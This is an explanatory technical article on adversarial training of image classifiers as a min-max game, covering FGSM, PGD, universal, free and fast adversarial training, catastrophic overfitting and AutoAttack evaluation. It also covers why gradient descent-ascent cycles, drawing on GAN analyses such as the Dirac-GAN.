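# Training robust classifiers by gradient descent and ascent, and the connection to GAN training

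## What game do a classifier and an attacker play?

A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as an image, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most image classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many numerical parameters, θ. Training adjusts θ by gradient descent, which measures the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. It then computes how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, and adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. The resulting network can do very well on ordinary test images and still fail on adversarial examples, which are images that someone has deliberately altered slightly. Adversarial training tries to prevent these failures by training the network on adversarial examples, computing new ones as θ changes.

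Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made adversarial examples from handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images. A conventionally trained network misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Networks trained on digits with random noise, which changed each pixel by up to the same amount, still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of the adversarial examples, depending on the kind of noise. Random noise is a poor substitute for an attack because its effects on the network's output mostly cancel, whereas an attacker chooses pixel changes whose effects add up.

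### The budget and the objective

The perturbation budget ε limits how much the attacker can alter an image. Without it, the attacker could simply replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. The budget is usually a bound on the max norm, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where δ is the change to the image. Every pixel may change, but none by more than ε. How large a change this permits depends on the pixel scale. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used ε = 0.3 for MNIST, with pixels running from 0 to 1, and ε = 8 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with pixels running from 0 to 255. The CIFAR-10 budget is about 0.031 on the MNIST scale. *Machine vs Machine* (Hamm and Mehra, 2017) used pixels running from −1 to 1, so its largest budget, 0.4, permits the same change as 0.2 on the zero-to-one scale. A budget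 above 0.5 on that scale makes the game pointless, because the attacker can turn every image uniformly grey.

For an image x with label y, the worst perturbation is the δ within the budget that makes the loss L(θ, x + δ, y) largest. The robust loss is the average of these worst cases, and robust training looks for the θ that makes it smallest. On N training images the problem is

min over θ of (1/N) Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ].

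Each δᵢ appears in only one term of the sum, so maximising the terms one by one gives the same result as maximising the whole average at once, a rewriting that Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) set out in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*. Put all the δᵢ together into one variable φ, write f(θ, φ) for the average loss, and the problem becomes

min over θ of max over φ of f(θ, φ).

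This is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses. One player controls θ and tries to lower f, while the other controls φ and tries to raise it. If the inner maximum is small at some θ, no permitted perturbation does much damage there, whatever algorithm the attacker runs. This guarantee makes the formulation attractive, but nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network at any useful scale, so practical attacks approximate it.

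### FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, replaces the loss with its straight-line approximation around the clean image. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, the loss at x + δ is roughly L(θ, x, y) + g·δ. The product g·δ is largest when each pixel moves the full distance ε in the direction given by the sign of its own entry in g:

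x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

One gradient computation suffices. The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute entries of g, so it can grow with the number of pixels even though no single pixel moves further. In logistic regression, a two-class model whose output depends only on w·x + b, FGSM finds the exact worst case. With labels y = ±1 the robust loss on one input is then

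log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))),

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The attacker has dropped out of the problem altogether, and what remains is an ordinary minimisation. Deep networks have no such formula, and the straight-line approximation can be poor a distance ε away from x.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with the curvature by taking several smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each one:

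δ ← clip( δ + σ · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δ, y)) ).

Here σ is the attacker's step size, and "clip" brings every entry of δ back between −ε and ε and every pixel back into its valid range. The attacker's steps increase the loss, but the method is called "descent" because they descend the negative of the loss. Mądry and colleagues started from a random point within the ε limit and took 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST, and 7 steps of 2 on CIFAR-10 during training. To see how close PGD comes to the true maximum, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but acknowledged that PGD might miss isolated perturbations with much higher loss.

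### What the attacker controls

So far φ has been a list with a separate perturbation for each input. This attacker is the most flexible but also the most cumbersome. For the 60,000 MNIST training images of 784 pixels each, φ contains about 47 million numbers. None of them help with a new image, so the attacker must run the optimisation again for it.

φ can also be a single perturbation that the attacker adds to every input. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that one barely visible pattern can make a classifier fail on most natural images, and that such patterns carry over well from one network to another. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) gives 10/255 as a popular budget, on the zero-to-one scale. On MNIST this φ would have 784 entries, however large the data set.

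Or φ can be the weights of an attack network, a second neural network that takes in a clean image and outputs an altered one. Hamm and Mehra used a small one, with three fully connected layers of 300 units, and fed it the true label along with the image. Once trained, it attacks a new image in one forward pass. Its weights are an ordinary parameter vector, so both players are neural networks trained by gradient methods.

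An attacker who chooses a separate perturbation for each training example can choose the same one for every example, or match the output of any attack network that respects the budget. The exact maximum over separate perturbations is therefore at least as high as the maximum for either restricted attacker. This ordering holds only for exact maxima. FGSM is a one-step approximation, and Hamm and Mehra found attack networks that did far more damage than FGSM to classifiers hardened against FGSM.

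### Who moves first

Whoever deploys a classifier fixes θ. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows θ and computes φ for it, so the classifier is the leader and the attacker is the follower. This order makes a large practical difference. When Hamm and Mehra attacked an undefended MNIST network using FGSM with a budget of 0.1 on their scale, its error rose from 2.6% to 44.6%. They then retrained the network on a mixture of clean and altered images. Its error on the original adversarial examples fell to 1.0%, but new FGSM examples computed against the retrained network raised its error to 43.5%, about one percentage point lower than before retraining.

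The sensible score for a leader is thus its loss against its own best attacker, F(θ) = max over φ of f(θ, φ). A minimax point is a θ that makes F as low as possible. Reversing the order gives the maximin problem, max over φ of min over θ of f(θ, φ), in which the attacker commits to φ and the classifier adapts. That is a less realistic story about security, though it supplies a useful lower bound, since the maximin value is never above the minimax value. To prove this, take any θ′ and any φ′. Then

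min over θ of f(θ, φ′) ≤ f(θ′, φ′) ≤ max over φ of f(θ′, φ).

The left end does not depend on θ′ and the right end does not depend on φ′, so the inequality still holds when we choose φ′ to maximize the left end and θ′ to minimize the right end. The resulting values are the maximin and the minimax, respectively.

The two can be far apart. Suppose there are only two classifiers and two attacks, with these invented losses:

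| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Worst case for the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Classifier B | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Best case for the classifier | 0.1 | 0.2 | |

If the classifier moves first, it should choose B, which gives a minimax value of 0.7. If the attacker moves first, it should choose Attack 2, which gives a maximin value of 0.2. Either player therefore does better by 0.5 when moving second.

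A saddle point is a pair (θ₀, φ₀) from which neither player gains by moving alone. In a zero-sum game, this is the same as a pure Nash equilibrium. The table has no saddle point. From A and Attack 1, the attacker switches to Attack 2, the classifier switches to B, the attacker returns to Attack 1, the classifier returns to A, and the cycle repeats. If the 0.7 were lowered to 0.15, B and Attack 2 would form a saddle point, with minimax and maximin both equal to 0.2. The two values always agree when a saddle point exists, because max over φ of f(θ₀, φ) equals f(θ₀, φ₀), which equals min over θ of f(θ, φ₀), so the minimax can be no higher than the maximin. Being a minimax point is a weaker condition than being a saddle point, and the definitions don't guarantee that a game between neural networks has a saddle point. Mądry and colleagues call the whole min-max objective a "saddle point problem",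 whether or not a saddle point exists.

### The same game in GANs

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) pose a min-max problem of the same form for a different purpose, which is to produce new data that resemble a training set. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained two networks against each other. The generator G turns random noise z into a sample G(z). The discriminator D takes a sample and estimates the probability that it came from the real data and not from G. The objective is

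min over G of max over D of E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

with the first average over real data x and the second over noise z. For a fixed generator the best discriminator is D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)), where p_data and p_g are the densities of real and generated samples. The minimum over G is −log 4, and a generator reaches it only when the two distributions coincide and D equals ½ everywhere. That result concerns arbitrary functions G and D, and it does not carry over to gradient steps on network weights. The seating of the players is easy to get wrong. The generator produces inputs that fool a classifier, much as an attack network does, but it sits in the outer minimisation, where robust training has the classifier, and the discriminator sits in the attacker's inner place. Many GANs also depart from this objective in practice. When D confidently rejects the samples,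 the generator's gradient nearly vanishes, so the generator is often set to maximise log D(G(z)) instead. The game is then no longer zero-sum, as Goodfellow (2017) notes in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, and no single f describes it.

### Measuring robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right under a named attack. It is an upper bound on accuracy in the true worst case, because a different attack might succeed on images where this one failed. Mądry and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 network that scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. The FGSM figure therefore overstates the network's robustness by at least ten points.

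More steps do not always help, because the gradient itself can be uninformative. Suppose a defence multiplies a network's logits (its class scores before their conversion into probabilities) by a large constant. No decision changes, but the probability of the chosen class rounds to 1, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, and PGD has nothing to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, assembled AutoAttack to catch such cases without tuning by hand. It contains four attacks:

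- a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that halves its own step size when progress stalls;
- the same method aimed at particular wrong classes, with a loss that divides one difference of logits by another, so that rescaling the logits has no effect;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on 49 published models without random components. For all but one, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and in 13 cases the gap was more than ten percentage points. One CIFAR-10 defence with a reported robust accuracy of 31.4% kept an accuracy of 89.48% under the cross-entropy attack but fell to 0% under the attack whose loss is unaffected by rescaling. The robust accuracy of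 the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%. Their conjecture about PGD thus seems fairly accurate for their own networks but unreliable for other people's defences.

AutoAttack is still commonly used, for example in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). But it is only a set of attacks, and Croce and Hein offer it as a minimum test for new defences. Liang and colleagues found that its fixed iteration limit often stops the search before it finds the best perturbation. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, therefore lists each defence's best known accuracy beside its AutoAttack figure, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes. Only a mathematical proof can give a lower bound on robust accuracy, and for most networks nobody has a tight one. An exception is an MNIST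 network in Croce and Hein's survey, which has a proven accuracy of at least 93.32% at ε = 0.3 and an accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two.

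## How are the classifier's and the attacker's updates scheduled?

Gradient descent and ascent can be scheduled in different ways, depending on how many steps the classifier and the attacker each take and whether one's update uses the result of the other's latest update. These choices largely determine how much computation training takes. Each update of θ uses a batch, a small random group of training images, often 128. A forward pass computes the loss, and a backward pass then works back through the network's layers to obtain gradients. Backward passes take most of the computing time. Once a backward pass has reached the weights of the first layer, it needs little more work to reach the pixels. One pass can therefore supply the gradients for both players, provided that both gradients are computed at the same θ and φ.

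### Three schedules

Simultaneous updates exploit this. Each iteration computes both gradients at the current values, and then both players move:

θ_new = θ − λ · ∇θ f(θ, φ)

φ_new = clip( φ + σ · sign(∇φ f(θ, φ)) ).

This takes one backward pass, as ordinary training does. With alternating updates, the classifier moves in the same way, but the attacker then computes its gradient at the classifier's new parameters:

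φ_new = clip( φ + σ · sign(∇φ f(θ_new, φ)) ).

The attacker's gradient now needs a separate backward pass, for a total of two. The attacker can also update before the classifier.

In multi-step adversarial training, θ stays fixed while the attacker takes K steps, and then the classifier takes one:

repeat K times: φ ← clip( φ + σ · sign(∇φ f(θ, φ)) )

then: θ ← θ − λ · ∇θ f(θ, φ).

This takes K + 1 backward passes. Measured training time is nearly proportional to the number of backward passes per update. In *Fast Is Better Than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) timed three methods on the same graphics card for the equivalent of one epoch (one run through the training images) on CIFAR-10. The method with one backward pass per update took 13.08 seconds, the one with two took 25.36, and the one with eight took 104.94.

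Huang, Xu and colleagues trained classifiers on a min-max objective in *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (2015). According to Mądry and colleagues, that paper treated the inner maximisation as hard to solve and used an attacker that took only one step. Mądry and colleagues later made many steps the standard, with 41 backward passes per classifier update on MNIST and eight on CIFAR-10. Their attacker starts from a new random perturbation each time an image comes up. They saw no benefit in trying several starting points within a batch, because the image would get a new one in the next epoch.

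A small classifier can fail to learn anything useful when trained against a strong attacker. When Mądry and colleagues trained low-capacity networks against PGD, the networks assigned every image to the same class, although ordinary training of the same networks produced accurate classifiers. Larger networks reached a lower robust loss.

### One perturbation for every image

In *Universal Adversarial Training*, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers against a universal perturbation φ. Earlier proposals for this game computed a new perturbation iteratively after each classifier update, which was very slow. Shafahi and colleagues instead kept one φ throughout training and updated it once per batch. Each step follows the sign of the gradient averaged over the batch and uses the whole budget, σ = ε. On CIFAR-10, the classifier and the attacker each took 80,000 steps.

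Their main version alternates. They also tried simultaneous updates, reasoning that the order should matter little when φ hardly depends on any particular image. The CIFAR-10 results, for ε = 8/255, were:

| Training | Backward passes per update | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under universal attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| Universal, simultaneous | 1 | 93.5% | 86.1% |
| Universal, alternating | 2 | 93.5% | 91.8% |
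| PGD with 7 steps | 8 | 87.25% | 86.1% |

Simultaneous updates raised the error rate under attack from 8.2% to 13.9%, although Shafahi and colleagues call the loss slight. The difference was much larger on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. With ε = 10/255, AlexNet, an older image network, kept 42.0% accuracy under universal attack after alternating training and 28.3% after simultaneous training. The clean accuracies were almost the same, at 49.5% and 48.4%. The order of updates therefore matters even when the attack isn't tailored to individual images, and simultaneous training saved computation but made the network considerably less robust.

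Training against a universal perturbation gives limited protection from attackers who tailor the perturbation to each image. Under 20-step PGD, the CIFAR-10 network trained with alternating updates kept 17.2% accuracy, compared with 45.8% for the network trained against PGD. Yet a network trained on FGSM examples, which also takes two passes but uses a separate perturbation for each image, kept 0.0%. Accuracy under PGD also depended on the attacker's update rule, falling to 2.57% when Shafahi and colleagues updated the universal perturbation with Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes, instead of the sign rule.

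### "Free" adversarial training

Every batch helps to improve a universal perturbation, but when each image has its own perturbation, one backward pass per batch gives the attacker only one step per image per epoch. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, gave the attacker more steps by using each batch m times in a row. Each use takes one backward pass, which updates both θ and the perturbations. They divided the number of epochs by m, so the total number of updates, and hence the compute, stayed about the same as in ordinary training.

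The method does not reset the perturbations when a new batch arrives. On the first of the m updates, each image therefore carries a perturbation left over from some other image. From the second update on, the perturbation includes at least one step computed for the image itself, although that step used the value of θ from before the classifier's latest move. This probably helps to explain why m = 2 gives much less robustness than m = 8. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255 and a wide residual network, the results were:

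| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.83% | 41.15% | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.94% | 46.31% | 785 |
| PGD with 7 steps | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |

Free training with m = 8 thus matched multi-step training in about a seventh of the time, though its clean accuracy was 1.3 points lower. Five repeated runs gave almost identical results. On CIFAR-100, free training with m = 8 did better than 7-step PGD both on clean images (62.13% against 59.87%) and under attack (25.88% against 22.76%).

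Free training compared less favourably on ImageNet. At ε = 4/255, a 50-layer residual network trained this way with m = 4 kept 31.8% accuracy under 100-step PGD after 3,016 minutes of training. The same network trained against 2-step PGD kept 36.3%, but took 10,435 minutes. Free training of a 152-layer network reached 36.0%. It took about 2.4 times as long as free training of the 50-layer network, but still less time than the 2-step PGD run. Whether free training is preferable on ImageNet depends on whether the larger network's extra computation is acceptable when the classifier is in use.

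When batches are repeated, the network may forget images it hasn't seen for a while. To measure this effect separately, Shafahi and colleagues repeated batches in ordinary training, without an attacker. Small values of m reduced clean accuracy only slightly, but large values reduced it drastically. At m = 16, the networks were still more accurate on clean images than those trained with 7-step PGD. More repetition doesn't always increase robustness either. On ImageNet at ε = 2/255, robust accuracy was 43.4% with m = 4 and 40.0% with m = 8.

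The method is still in use. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) applied it to 36 image networks, including vision transformers. As a side effect, adversarial examples computed on one freely trained network were unusually effective against others. At a budget of 16/255, they reduced the average accuracy of other freely trained networks to 13.16%, compared with 48.09% for examples computed on conventionally trained networks.

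### Restarting the attacker or keeping it

If a multi-step attacker starts each batch from a random perturbation, its earlier attacks affect the next one only through the changes they caused in θ. If K steps bring the attack near the worst case, the classifier's updates roughly minimise a fixed function, the robust loss F(θ), and training resembles ordinary minimisation with a gradient that takes a lot of computation.

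When φ persists between classifier updates, the next update depends on both θ and φ, and φ reflects the earlier history of training. This makes an attacker that takes a single step per batch much stronger, because its steps add up over thousands of batches. However, φ may suit an earlier classifier better than the current one, and the two players can cycle. In GAN training, the discriminator's weights also carry over from one generator update to the next, because retraining it from scratch each time would take far too much computation. Adversarial training with an attack network or a universal perturbation works the same way, since the network's weights or the perturbation carry over between classifier updates.

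Free training keeps the perturbations from one batch and applies them to the different images in the next. Wong and colleagues doubted that this helped and tested it with a simpler method, training CIFAR-10 networks with one FGSM step per batch and changing only where the step started. Starting from the previous batch's perturbation gave 42.37% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts. Starting from random noise gave 44.01%, and starting from zero gave 0.00%. The benefit thus came from starting somewhere other than zero, and carrying over the perturbation added nothing. Memory may still help other kinds of attacker. A perturbation designed for a picture of a ship is not much help against a picture of a dog, but a universal perturbation or an attack network retains something that applies to both.

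### One step from a random start

In Wong and colleagues' "fast" adversarial training, the attacker draws a random perturbation within the budget for each batch, takes one FGSM step and clips the result. The classifier then takes its own step. This needs two backward passes per classifier update, twice as many as free training, but it doesn't repeat batches. Increasing the attacker's step from ε to 1.25ε raised robust accuracy to 46.06%, about the same as with free training.

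Wong and colleagues also computed the exact robust accuracy of two small MNIST networks by mixed-integer programming, which can prove that no permitted perturbation changes a prediction. They trained both networks at ε = 0.3 but checked them at ε = 0.1, because the computation was too large at 0.3. The proven accuracy was 96.8% for the network trained with fast adversarial training and 96.7% for the one trained against 40-step PGD, so the weak attacker produced real robustness, at least in this small case.

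They then sped up all the methods with low-precision arithmetic and a learning rate λ that rises from zero to a maximum and falls again. To reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, fast training needed 15 epochs and 6.3 minutes, free training needed 80 epochs and 17.4 minutes, and 7-step PGD needed 10 epochs and 17.5 minutes. Free training lost its large speed advantage over multi-step training, mainly because it benefits less from the new learning-rate schedule. Training time depends on how many updates a method needs as well as on the number of backward passes per update.

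On ImageNet at ε = 2/255, fast training reached 43.4% robust accuracy in about 12 hours, and free training reached 43.3% in about 52 hours. Low-precision arithmetic reduced the time for free training to about 39 hours. At ε = 4/255, free training was slightly more robust, at 31.1% compared with 30.2% for fast training.

Wong and colleagues conclude that one-step training with a random start is as effective as PGD training. It does match the robustness that multi-step training had reached in 2017, but in their own CIFAR-10 results, extra steps still improved robustness. The sped-up 7-step method reached 50.69% robust accuracy in 68.8 minutes, over four points more than their best one-step network, which took only 12 minutes to train.

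### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training can also fail completely. During training, accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to about zero, even on the training images, while accuracy under FGSM remains high. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. In their experiments, it occurred when the attacker started from zero, and also when it started from a random point but took a step of 2ε, which always pushes every pixel to the edge of the budget. They recommended checking PGD accuracy on a few training images and stopping training when it collapses. With early stopping, the zero-start network reached 38.86% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy was only 71.14%, compared with 85.32% for the network trained from a random start.

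Networks may overfit to FGSM examples because FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation can carry information about the label. Mądry and colleagues saw this overfitting when the perturbation limit ε was large, and attributed it to the narrow range of examples that FGSM produces. Wong and colleagues similarly suggest that the network never trains on intermediate changes, since FGSM from a zero start changes each pixel by ε or not at all. This can't be the whole explanation, because free training, as Shafahi and colleagues set out the algorithm, produces robust networks even though it also starts from zero and moves by exactly ε. Apart from any clipping to the valid pixel range, its changes take only the values −ε, 0 and ε.

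*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the failure to a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a pattern in the training images and the network learns to respond to the pattern instead of the content. In fast adversarial training, the attacker's perturbations supply the pattern by accident. The experiments used CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255, twice the usual budget, where fast training collapses easily. The collapsed network correctly classified 80.80% of clean images and 76.62% of FGSM examples, but 0.00% of examples from 10-step PGD.

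To test the explanation, they kept a running average of the perturbation directions for each class and added a loss term that pushes individual perturbations away from their class average. Training then remained stable, and the final network kept 33.99% accuracy under the same PGD attack. This is stronger evidence than the resemblance between collapsed and backdoored networks, because the experiment changes the supposed cause. It isn't conclusive, though, because the extra term might stabilise training for some other reason, and Zhao and colleagues find that the class-specific pattern makes up only a small part of the perturbations in some collapsed networks.

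They also tried two remedies from research on backdoors. One is to interrupt training after a collapse and fine-tune the network on clean images for an epoch. This restores robustness, but they report that the collapse tends to recur. The other is a penalty on weights that lie far from the average absolute weight in their layer, since collapsed networks contain unusually many of these. The penalty prevented collapse in all three runs. Final accuracy under AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks, was 15.70% when the penalty was added to fast training and 22.21% when it was added to FGSM-MEP, a one-step method that builds its starting perturbations from those of earlier epochs. An earlier remedy, which makes the network's predictions on clean and altered images agree, gave 15.82% and 22.40% in the same two settings, so the new penalty works about as well. Without a remedy, FGSM-MEP collapsed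 too, so memory in the attacker was not enough to prevent the failure.

*Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divided each batch into four groups according to the network's confidence in its predictions, then doubled the perturbation budget for only one group, from 8/255 to 16/255. Training was more likely to collapse when that group contained the low-confidence images, most of which the network already misclassified. Larger perturbations to high-confidence images did not destabilise training. When each batch was divided into 32 groups, halving the budget for the group with the lowest confidence improved clean accuracy by 1.06 points and accuracy under PGD by 0.47 points.

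This is compatible with the backdoor account, since a network that cannot recognise the object in a heavily altered image is more likely to rely on the perturbation. Based on the experiment, Zhao and colleagues propose a remedy called DDG, which gives each image its own budget between 4/255 and 12/255, with larger budgets for images that the network classifies confidently. DDG also adjusts the training labels for misclassified images and penalises differences between predictions before and after the attacker's step.

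### One step against ten

The same work compares DDG with other methods on CIFAR-10, using an 18-layer residual network and ε = 8/255. Two of the methods in its comparison use ten attacker steps: MART, which treats misclassified images differently from the rest, and LAS-AWP, which learns its attack strategy during training. FGSM-PGK is a one-step method that uses prior information to guide its attacks. For the checkpoint of each network with the best accuracy under 10-step PGD, the results were:

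| Training | Attacker steps per classifier update | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 50-step PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAS-AWP | 10 | 82.92% | 55.20% | 49.46% |
| FGSM-PGK | 1 | 81.52% | 55.36% | 48.94% |
| DDG | 1 | 82.67% | 59.33% | 48.08% |
| MART | 10 | 82.03% | 53.53% | 47.74% |
| Free | 1 | 81.38% | 47.62% | 44.37% |
| Fast, random start | 1 | 83.69% | 45.96% | 42.80% |

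DDG leads by about four points under PGD, but LAS-AWP and FGSM-PGK both do better under AutoAttack. Zhao and colleagues nonetheless describe DDG as the most robust method under nearly all attacks. The AutoAttack results are the safer guide, and DDG's 11-point drop from PGD to AutoAttack suggests that part of its advantage is specific to PGD.

The best one-step method in the table is within about half a point of the best ten-step method, while plain fast training is almost seven points behind it. Much of the difference once attributed to the number of steps must therefore come from other parts of the training procedure. The gap was wider on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller images, where LAS-AWP reached 18.21% under AutoAttack and the best one-step method reached 17.00%.

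The schedule might also affect generalisation, meaning how well performance on the training images carries over to new ones. Multi-step training avoids catastrophic overfitting in these experiments, but it can lose robustness on test images more gradually. On Tiny-ImageNet, MART's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 15.53% at its best checkpoint to 9.26% at the end of training, while free training's was 13.67% at both points. LAS-AWP, which uses ten attacker steps, did not decline either, so these results don't show that simultaneous updates prevented a decline in free training. Free training's higher test accuracy on CIFAR-100 is also hard to interpret, because a network can do better on new images either by fitting the training images better or by having a smaller drop in accuracy from training images to new ones. Separating the two would require robust accuracy on the training images as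 well, for schedules that share the same loss, network and learning rate.

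## Why do descent and ascent cycle or diverge?

In ordinary training, every sufficiently small gradient step lowers the loss. With two players, the classifier's steps lower f and the attacker's steps raise it. Because they have no shared loss to lower, they can keep moving forever, even in a game whose solution is obvious.

### One number each

Let θ and φ be single numbers, and let f(θ, φ) = θφ. The saddle point is (0, 0), because when either player is at zero the other can't change the loss. Similar products appear in real classifiers such as logistic regression, where the loss on an altered image depends on w·(x + δ), which includes the product w·δ of the classifier's weights w and the attacker's perturbation δ.

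The gradient in θ is φ, and the gradient in φ is θ. With λ = σ = 0.1 and plain gradient steps, without signs or clipping, simultaneous updates are

θ_new = θ − 0.1φ

φ_new = φ + 0.1θ.

Each step therefore multiplies the pair (θ, φ) by the matrix

M_sim = [ 1, −0.1 ; 0.1, 1 ],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Squaring the two new values and adding them makes the cross terms cancel, which leaves θ_new² + φ_new² = 1.01(θ² + φ²). The distance from the origin grows by a factor of √1.01, or about 1.005, at every step. After 100 steps it is 1.01⁵⁰ ≈ 1.64 times what it was. The pair also turns by about 5.7 degrees per step, so it spirals outwards and goes round once every 63 steps.

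The distance from the origin grows because the players take straight steps along a curved path. If both players moved continuously, the pair would travel round a circle. A finite step follows the tangent to that circle, so it always ends outside the circle. Smaller steps slow the growth but don't stop it. The distance grows by about 37% per turn when both step sizes are 0.1, and by about 3% when they are 0.01. If the step sizes shrink towards zero quickly enough, the growth stops, but the pair still doesn't reach the origin. *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms* (Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher, 2020) points out that the pair settles into an orbit whose size depends on where it started.

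With alternating updates the attacker uses the classifier's new value, so φ_new = φ + 0.1(θ − 0.1φ), and the matrix becomes

M_alt = [ 1, −0.1 ; 0.1, 0.99 ].

The update matrix has determinant 1 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, so the update preserves area. Its eigenvalues are 0.995 ± 0.0999i, both with absolute value exactly 1. The quantity θ² + φ² − 0.1θφ stays constant, so the pair (θ, φ) stays on an ellipse about 5% longer than it is wide and neither converges nor diverges.

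*Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) proves the general version for f = θᵀAφ, where θ and φ are vectors and A is any matrix. Alternating updates conserve a similar quantity and cycle as long as the step sizes λ and σ satisfy √(λσ) ≤ 2/‖A‖, where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. In the one-number game that limit is 2, twenty times the step size used above.

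### The eigenvalue test

Near a point where both gradients vanish, any smooth joint update behaves like multiplication by a fixed matrix. This matrix is the Jacobian J, which holds the derivatives of the new (θ, φ) with respect to the old. For simultaneous updates it is

J = [ I − λf_θθ, −λf_θφ ; σf_φθ, I + σf_φφ ],

where I is the identity matrix and the subscripts denote second derivatives of f. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, set out the test. If all the eigenvalues of J have absolute value below 1, training that starts close enough converges, and the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor per step. If any eigenvalue has absolute value above 1, training generally doesn't converge to that point. If all of them lie exactly on the unit circle, training may converge, diverge or do neither, but any convergence will generally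 be slow.

The eigenvalues also determine how small the steps have to be. When both players use step size h, each eigenvalue of J is 1 + h(a + bi), where a measures how strongly the gradients pull the pair towards the point (if negative) or push it away (if positive), and b measures how fast they rotate it around the point. The squared absolute value is 1 + 2ha + h²(a² + b²), which is below 1 only if a is negative and h is less than 2|a|/(a² + b²). In ordinary minimisation b is zero because the matrix of second derivatives is symmetric, but in a game |b| can be much larger than |a|.

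Adding a little curvature to the one-number game gives f = 0.005θ² + θφ − 0.005φ². This function is convex in θ and concave in φ, which makes it one of the best-behaved kinds of min-max problem. Its eigenvalues have a = −0.01 and b = ±1. Simultaneous updates converge only for h below about 0.02, so they still diverge at the earlier step size of 0.1. Even at the best step size, about 0.01, halving the distance to the solution takes nearly 14,000 steps.

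### The Dirac-GAN

Mescheder and colleagues used the test to explain why GAN training often fails to settle. Their example, the Dirac-GAN, is as small as a GAN can be. All the real data sit at the number 0, and the generator puts all its samples at a single number θ. The discriminator gives each point x the score φx and tries to make the score high for generated samples. With g(t) = −log(1 + e⁻ᵗ), the objective is

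f(θ, φ) = g(θφ) + g(0),

which the generator minimises and the discriminator maximises. The only equilibrium is θ = φ = 0, where the generator reproduces the data and the discriminator cannot tell the two apart.

Near that point f is approximately θφ/2 plus a constant, so the GAN behaves like the one-number game there. Mescheder and colleagues proved that simultaneous updates move away from the equilibrium at every step, whatever the step size and starting point. With alternating updates, the eigenvalues lie on the unit circle as long as √(n_g·n_d)·h/2 is at most 2, where n_g and n_d are the numbers of generator and discriminator steps per round. Extra discriminator steps therefore can't bring the eigenvalues inside the circle, and in the experiments θ and φ moved in stable cycles.

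While the generator's samples are to the right of the data, the discriminator's slope φ increases and pushes them left. The slope is therefore steepest when the samples reach the data, so they overshoot. The discriminator then has to reverse its slope to bring them back, and the cycle repeats from the other side. Even a generator that starts exactly on the data doesn't stay there, because nothing pushes the discriminator's slope to zero.

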